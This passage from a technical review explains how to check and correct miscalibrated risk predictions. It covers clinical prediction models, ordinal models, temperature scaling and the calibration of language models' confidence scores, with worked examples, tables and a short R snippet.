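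That count is too low if the analyst tested every predictor to decide which ones to relax. Edlinger and colleagues point out that such testing considers as many parameters as a model with separate weights for every predictor. A bootstrap check therefore has to repeat the tests in every bootstrap sample. The researchers did not include partial models in their simulations, and they leave open whether the tests can reliably detect the violations that cause serious miscalibration.

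To avoid the yes-or-no decision, Harrell recommends a Bayesian partial proportional odds model, in which a prior distribution pulls the differences between thresholds towards zero. The pull is strong in small samples and fades as the sample grows. He tested this on simulated trials with 100 patients per arm, where the true odds ratios at two thresholds were 1.56 and 2.25.

| Prior standard deviation of the difference | Error at the lower threshold | Error at the upper threshold |
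|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (in effect proportional odds) | 0.358 | 0.311 |
| 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.276 |
| 50 (in effect no restriction) | 0.308 | 0.280 |

The errors are root mean squared errors of the log odds ratio. Harrell writes that a standard deviation of 2 is best, but his results show the smallest errors at 0.5. Relaxing the proportional odds assumption helped, but the prior was barely better than no restriction, probably because this model had only one extra coefficient. The prior should matter more with many predictors and a rare grade.

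*Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds* (2023) deals with that case using PRESTO, a method that penalises the absolute difference between a predictor's weights at neighbouring thresholds. The penalty can make some differences exactly zero, so proportional odds can hold for some predictors and pairs of thresholds but not others. The model then uses data from the better-balanced lower thresholds to help estimate the weights for a rare highest grade. In simulated and real data, PRESTO could outperform both the proportional odds model and a separate logistic regression for the rare grade, even when most of the true differences were not zero.

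## Correct a model that fails the checks

Analysts can often correct a miscalibrated model without rebuilding it. They can choose from four corrections, each of which needs more data than the one before because it estimates more coefficients.

| Pattern in the checks | Correction | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Slope near 1, calibration-in-the-large away from 0 | Shift the intercept | 1 |
| Slope away from 1, curve close to the line given by the intercept and slope | Refit the intercept and slope | 2 |
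| Curve bends away from that line | Fit a flexible map | 3 or more |
| Errors among patients with the same prediction | Refit the model | one per predictor, plus the intercept |

The first three corrections use only the predictions, so they work on any model. They also keep the cases in the same order, apart from ties, so they can't improve the AUC of a yes-or-no model. Refitting needs the predictor values.

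### Shift, stretch or refit

The analyst shifts the intercept by adding calibration-in-the-large to every logit. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had a calibration-in-the-large of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so this shift would remove most of its calibration error. A prediction of 10% would become 20%, and one of 50% would become 69%.

Refitting both coefficients replaces each logit L with a + bL, using the a and b from the same regression. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, recommends the shift when the frequency of the outcome has changed, and refitting both coefficients when the original weights may be overfitted. Refitting both multiplies every weight by b, so it assumes the weights are right relative to each other.

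*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* (2023) applied three of the corrections to a model that predicts a couple's chance of a live birth over several IVF cycles. These are some of the coefficients.

| | Original | Intercept shifted | Intercept and slope refitted | All weights refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second cycle instead of first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
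| Sperm injection (ICSI) instead of IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

The shift changed almost nothing, because the average prediction was already right. The slope was about 0.745, so the second correction reduced every weight by about a quarter. This was a compromise, because in the refit the effect of the second cycle shrank by only 5%, the effect of ICSI disappeared, and the effect of male infertility changed sign. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023), a reporting guideline, warns that simple corrections run into difficulty when the predictors' effects differ between the old and new data, as they did here.

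### Platt scaling and flexible maps

Machine learning researchers call a fitted logistic correction Platt scaling. Platt introduced it for support vector machines, which output an unbounded score rather than a probability. The method fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the score. If the score is a logit, this is the same as logistic recalibration.

Some analysts fit the logistic regression to the probability itself, and Kull and colleagues describe a problem with this. It treats the log odds as a linear function of the probability, which is wrong even for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, the logistic curve that leaves predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% unchanged turns 30% into 25% and 1% into 6%. No choice of coefficients leaves every prediction unchanged, so the correction can damage a model that was already calibrated. In two of their examples, it made the predictions worse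 on both log loss and the Brier score. Converting the probabilities to logits first avoids this, because a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 then change nothing.

When the calibration curve bends, the analyst needs a more flexible recalibration function, such as the three-coefficient curve of Kull and colleagues, a spline or isotonic regression. Kull and colleagues warn that isotonic regression tends to overfit small data sets.

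### How to choose between the corrections

A closed testing procedure selects the simplest correction that fits the new data about as well as a full refit. For a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the procedure has up to three steps, each a likelihood ratio test. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* used it on two models that predict death after heart valve replacement.

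1. Compare the original model with the refitted one (Q + 1 degrees of freedom). If the difference is not significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the intercept shift with the refit (Q degrees of freedom). If the difference is not significant, use the shift.
3. Otherwise, compare logistic recalibration with the refit (Q − 1 degrees of freedom). If the difference is not significant, use logistic recalibration. If it is, refit.

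Van Calster and colleagues extended the procedure to outcomes with several unordered categories and tested it on M4, the model for pregnancies that don't show on ultrasound. Recalibration greatly improved the predictions, but the procedure still chose a refit. This makes sense because M4's original data covered only 197 women, 12 of them with ectopic pregnancies. The two new data sets covered 1,422 and 873 women, with 128 and 126 ectopic pregnancies, so they contained far more information about the weights.

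Other evidence favours the simpler corrections. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) compared ways of updating a model repeatedly as new patients arrive. Every strategy was better than leaving the model unchanged, but refitting and closed testing never did better than recalibration, and they often needed much more data to match it. According to *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022), a review of published advice, recalibration is also often enough when the new data differ little from the old.

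Van Calster and colleagues also tried a compromise between recalibration and a full refit, which refits all the weights with a ridge penalty that pulls them towards their recalibrated values. This improved calibration in their case study. They recommend a full refit without a penalty only when every outcome category has many cases.

### When recalibration helps and when it does harm

Ebrahim's October 2026 simulation in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* also tested how much local data a correction needs. It fitted each of three corrections (an intercept shift, logistic recalibration and isotonic regression) to 100 or 500 new patients from the same population.

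Recalibration with 500 patients clearly helped only models that were already poor. It reduced the true ICI of FLIC, the penalised logistic regression, from 0.0190 to 0.0084 when FLIC had been developed on 200 patients with a 3% event rate. The intercept shift and logistic recalibration had little effect on models developed on 500 patients. Logistic recalibration raised the true ICI of FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 developed on 3,000 patients by 0.004 to 0.011. This is a large increase, because the ICI of FLIC and TabPFN-3.5 at a 10% event rate was between 0.006 and 0.009 before recalibration.

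Every correction fitted on 100 patients made the models developed on 500 patients worse. In one scenario with a 10% event rate, logistic recalibration more than doubled the ICI of TabPFN-3.5, from 0.0153 to 0.0346. Isotonic regression was the worst of the three corrections, whether fitted on 100 or 500 patients.

A correction replaces the model's own error with the error in the estimated coefficients, so it helps on average only if the model's error is larger. With a 10% event rate and an AUC of 0.80, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.31 with 100 patients and 0.14 with 500. TabPFN-3.5 had median slopes between 1.02 and 1.19 when developed on 200 or 500 patients, so a correction based on 100 patients would usually move its slope further from 1.

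When the event rate differs between populations, the model's calibration error is much larger than these standard errors. In the International Stroke Trial, 80% of the development patients but only 55% of the validation patients died or became dependent on others. Calibration-in-the-large was between −1.1 and −1.5. A sample of 500 patients is enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 0.1. Logistic recalibration reduced the ICI from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023. In a sepsis data set where the death rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, recalibration reduced the ICI from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033. Across the real data sets, a flexible test still found miscalibration in 37% to 100% of the recalibrated samples.

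Ebrahim recommends logistic recalibration on 500 or more local patients for models built on few patients or intended for a different population. He advises against it for a model built on a large sample from the same population. Whether 500 patients are enough depends on the event rate. At 3%, they include only about 15 events, which was enough to improve a model developed on about six events but would not be enough to improve a good one.

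### Check the corrected model on fresh cases

After an analyst refits the intercept and slope, checking calibration on the same patients always gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Isotonic regression likewise puts the whole calibration curve on the diagonal for those patients, because it assigns each group of patients that group's own event rate. Both results follow from the fitting method, so they would look just as good if the correction had made predictions worse for other patients.

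The simplest solution is to fit the correction on half of the local cases and check it on the other half. In R, with logits `L` and outcomes `Y`:

```
half <- sample(rep(1:2, length.out = length(Y)))
fit <- glm(Y ~ L, family = binomial, subset = half == 1)
L_new <- predict(fit, data.frame(L = L[half == 2]))
glm(Y[half == 2] ~ L_new, family = binomial)
```

The last line gives the slope of the corrected predictions on cases that were not used to fit the correction. If the local sample is small, cross-validation or the bootstrap uses it more efficiently, and the analyst can then fit the final correction to all the cases. Van Calster and colleagues used the bootstrap to check their updated versions of M4.

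The analyst should also redraw the smoothed curve, because errors can remain even when the slope is correct. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (2026) recalibrated the intercepts and slopes of four diabetes models in three groups: African migrants, residents of Soweto in South Africa, and participants in a Swedish health programme. Afterwards, the slopes were close to 1 in every group, but ICIs of up to 2.3% remained. Part of that is probably noise, since even a perfect model has an estimated ICI above 0.

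### Ordinal models: one correction or one per threshold

An ordinal model with proportional odds has one linear predictor, so an analyst can correct all its thresholds together. The model-specific recalibration of Edlinger and colleagues does this with one shared slope and a separate intercept for each threshold. An analyst can instead apply logistic recalibration separately at each threshold. For five grades and 11 predictors, the options need the following numbers of coefficients.

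| Correction | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| One slope for all thresholds | 5 |
| A separate slope at each threshold | 8 |
| Refit with proportional odds | 15 |
| Multinomial recalibration | 20 |
| Multinomial refit | 48 |

The common correction suits a model whose only fault is overfitting, because overfitting affects all the thresholds alike. It can't repair a failure of proportional odds. Suppose a model has slopes of 1.1, 0.85 and 0.6 at its lowest, middle and highest thresholds, and a model-specific slope of 0.85. The common correction multiplies every logit by 0.85, which changes the threshold slopes to about 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. The middle slope is now right and the slope at the highest threshold is closer to 1, but the slope at the lowest threshold is further from 1.

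Correcting each threshold separately brings every threshold slope to 1, but the corrected probabilities may contradict each other. Suppose the model gives a low-risk patient a 2.7% chance of at least two-vessel disease and a 0.9% chance of three-vessel disease. The correction has an intercept of 0.2 and a slope of 1.2 for the first threshold, and an intercept of −1.0 and a slope of 0.6 for the second. The corrected probabilities are 1.6% for at least two-vessel disease and 2.1% for three-vessel disease, so the probability of exactly two-vessel disease would be −0.5%.

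Unequal slopes cause the problem. If the analyst only shifts the intercepts of a proportional odds model, the logits for different thresholds stay parallel. Fewer patients reach a higher threshold, so shifts that match the observed rates also keep the predicted probabilities in order.

If doctors use only one threshold, the analyst can correct that threshold alone. If they need the probability of every grade, the analyst can correct each threshold separately, run an isotonic regression across each patient's thresholds, as OrdBoost does, and then check the slopes and curves again. Multinomial recalibration never produces contradictory probabilities, but it has 20 coefficients and so needs a large sample. If the model is miscalibrated because the proportional odds assumption fails, it is usually better to use such a sample to refit the model with separate weights at each threshold for the predictors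 that need them.

Recalibration can improve a model's calibration curves without making its predictions much better. *Automated Prediction of Glasgow Coma Scale Scores From Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2026) used clinical notes to predict a patient's level of consciousness on an ordered scale. Before recalibration, the model's higher predicted probabilities were too high. Recalibration moved the curves closer to the diagonal, but the ordinal Brier score stayed at 0.10.

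### Temperature scaling

A neural network classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before this step. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

With two possible answers whose numbers are x₁ and x₂, the probability of the first is

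p = exp(x₁/T) / [exp(x₁/T) + exp(x₂/T)],

so the odds are exp[(x₁ − x₂)/T] and

logit(p) = (x₁ − x₂)/T.

Temperature scaling multiplies the unscaled logit, x₁ − x₂, by 1/T, which is logistic recalibration with a slope of 1/T and an intercept of 0.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, needed calibrated probabilities from Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google. They asked it 40,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities and chose the temperature that minimised the expected calibration error (ECE), which was 3.3. Maximum likelihood could give a different temperature. A temperature of 3.3 corresponds to a slope of 0.30, so an uncorrected probability of 99% became 80%, and 90% became 66%. The ECE was still 0.09 after this correction. With so many questions, little of this can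 be chance, so the remaining error must be of a kind that changing the temperature can't correct, such as a bend in the curve or a preference for the answer labelled "a".

The missing intercept matters most when one outcome is rare. TabICLv2's default temperature of 0.9 moves every logit further from zero. When an event is rare, nearly all the logits are negative, so this lowers nearly every prediction. In Ebrahim's simulation with a 3% event rate and 3,000 development patients, the model's average prediction was about 2.4%.

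With more than two answers, temperature scaling changes the top answer's probability by an amount that depends on how the other answers share the rest, so it is no longer a recalibration of that probability alone. Suppose a model gives its top answer 60% on two questions. The other two answers have 20% each on the first question, and 39% and 1% on the second. A temperature of 2 reduces the top answer to 46% on the first question and 52% on the second. Halving the logit of 60% would give 55% on both.

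### Language models and the top answer

A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) applied logistic recalibration to 45 public models with between 7 million and 73 billion parameters. For each prediction, they replaced the probability p of the most likely token with a probability whose logit is a·logit(p) + b, and multiplied the probabilities of all the other tokens by a common factor to keep the total at 1. They fitted a and b on half of 96 recent texts, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

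The correction barely changed log loss, the average of −log of the probability given to the token that actually came next. The largest improvement was 0.044%, and one model got slightly worse. The top token's probability was already close to calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for the Pythia and Qwen models.

But this correction can't detect errors among the other tokens, because it keeps their probabilities in the same proportions. Suppose a model gives three answers 70%, 20% and 10%, and they are right 70%, 5% and 25% of the time. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, so the correction changes nothing, although the second answer's probability is four times too high. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues looked for such errors with vector scaling, which gives every token its own scale and offset. For the Pythia model with 70 million parameters,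 vector scaling reduced the log loss by only about a third of one percent, but this was about 34 times the reduction from the two-coefficient correction. A more flexible correction might therefore help even when a simpler one gains little.

These were base models, trained only to predict text. Chatbots are trained further on instructions and conversations, which can worsen their calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base versions and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned versions. It rose to 0.22 when the instruction-tuned versions also used the chat template, the text format that separates the user's messages from the model's.

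Part of the cause is that the models state more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when the same answer appears in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore put the model's answer into the user's message before asking how likely it was to be correct. This narrowed the gap between the instruction-tuned and base models without retraining. The method needs no labelled cases because it estimates no coefficients.

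### Recalibrated scores that predict little

A correction can calibrate a model's probabilities and still leave them almost useless. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied four open models that write programs. They measured confidence by averaging the token probabilities in each program, and ran tests to see whether the program worked. They then applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression with five-fold cross-validation, so they never tested a correction on the programs used to fit it.

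On MBPP+, a set of 378 programming tasks, CodeLlama solved 46%. Platt scaling reduced the Brier score of its average confidence from 0.459 to 0.248, which is the same score as giving every program a probability of 46% (0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248). On the harder BigCodeBench tasks, of which CodeLlama solved 6.5%, Platt scaling reduced the score from 0.856 to 0.061, which is also the score from giving every program a probability of 6.5% (0.065 × 0.935 = 0.061).

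The Brier skill score compares a model's predictions with predicting the overall rate for every case. It is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the Brier score of that baseline, so 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. After Platt scaling, CodeLlama's skill was about 0.001 on both sets of tasks. The highest skill for any combination of model, confidence measure and correction was 0.041.

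No correction of the scores could have done much better, because working and faulty programs had similar scores to begin with. Rathnasuriya and Yang calculated 17 measures of uncertainty from the generated programs, and none had an AUC above 0.70 on MBPP+ or another set of tasks. Better predictions would need other information. Some of it may be inside the model, since they found that the internal activity of two of the models differed between working and faulty programs. All four models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may have more informative confidence scores.

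### Find the cause before correcting

*Calibration*, the 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues, advises researchers to consider updating a model that is miscalibrated in a new setting. *Against reflexive recalibration* objects to doing this without first asking why the model is miscalibrated. It illustrates the danger with a model of cancer recurrence built at Hospital A. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently, and researchers there recalibrate it. Whether others should use the original or the recalibrated model depends on facts that aren't in the validation data.

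| Pathology practice | Better model |
|---|---|
| Hospital A is typical and B is unusual | the original, in most places |
| Hospital B is typical and A is unusual | the recalibrated one, in most places |
| Both approaches are common | whichever matches the hospital's own practice |
| There are three common approaches | a choice of three, including a new one for the third approach |
| Hospital B is about to adopt A's approach | the original, even at Hospital B |

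The recalibrated model would look equally good on Hospital B's past patients in all five cases.

The article also gives the real example of two dementia models whose predicted risks were too low for low-risk people and too high for high-risk people. The models were still miscalibrated after researchers refitted the intercept. The article attributes this to age, because the models were developed in a younger group and the relation of weight and cholesterol to dementia changes as people get older. Researchers can use this explanation to tell where else the models will fail, which they could not learn from a new intercept.

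It also objects to the advice to recalibrate for "local needs", because nobody has settled whether "local" means a hospital, a city or a continent. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds. A unit that small would need a long time to collect the 500 patients that Ebrahim recommends, and its practice might change in the meantime.

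The case against recalibrating first rests on a hypothetical example and published case histories. The article doesn't measure whether investigating causes leads to better predictions than recalibrating at once. It includes the caveats that investigations need expertise and data that may not be available, and that recalibration would help in many of its own scenarios. Its argument is weakest for a hospital that will use the corrected model only on its own patients and expects no change in practice. Recalibration then gives better probabilities whatever caused the miscalibration, if the sample is large enough.

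The argument is much stronger when the model caused the miscalibration. In the earlier example, doctors gave a drug to the patients with a predicted risk of 40%, and it halved their risk. Logistic recalibration would lower these patients' predicted risk to 20%. If doctors prescribed the drug only above 30%, these patients would no longer get it, and their risk would go back up to 40%.
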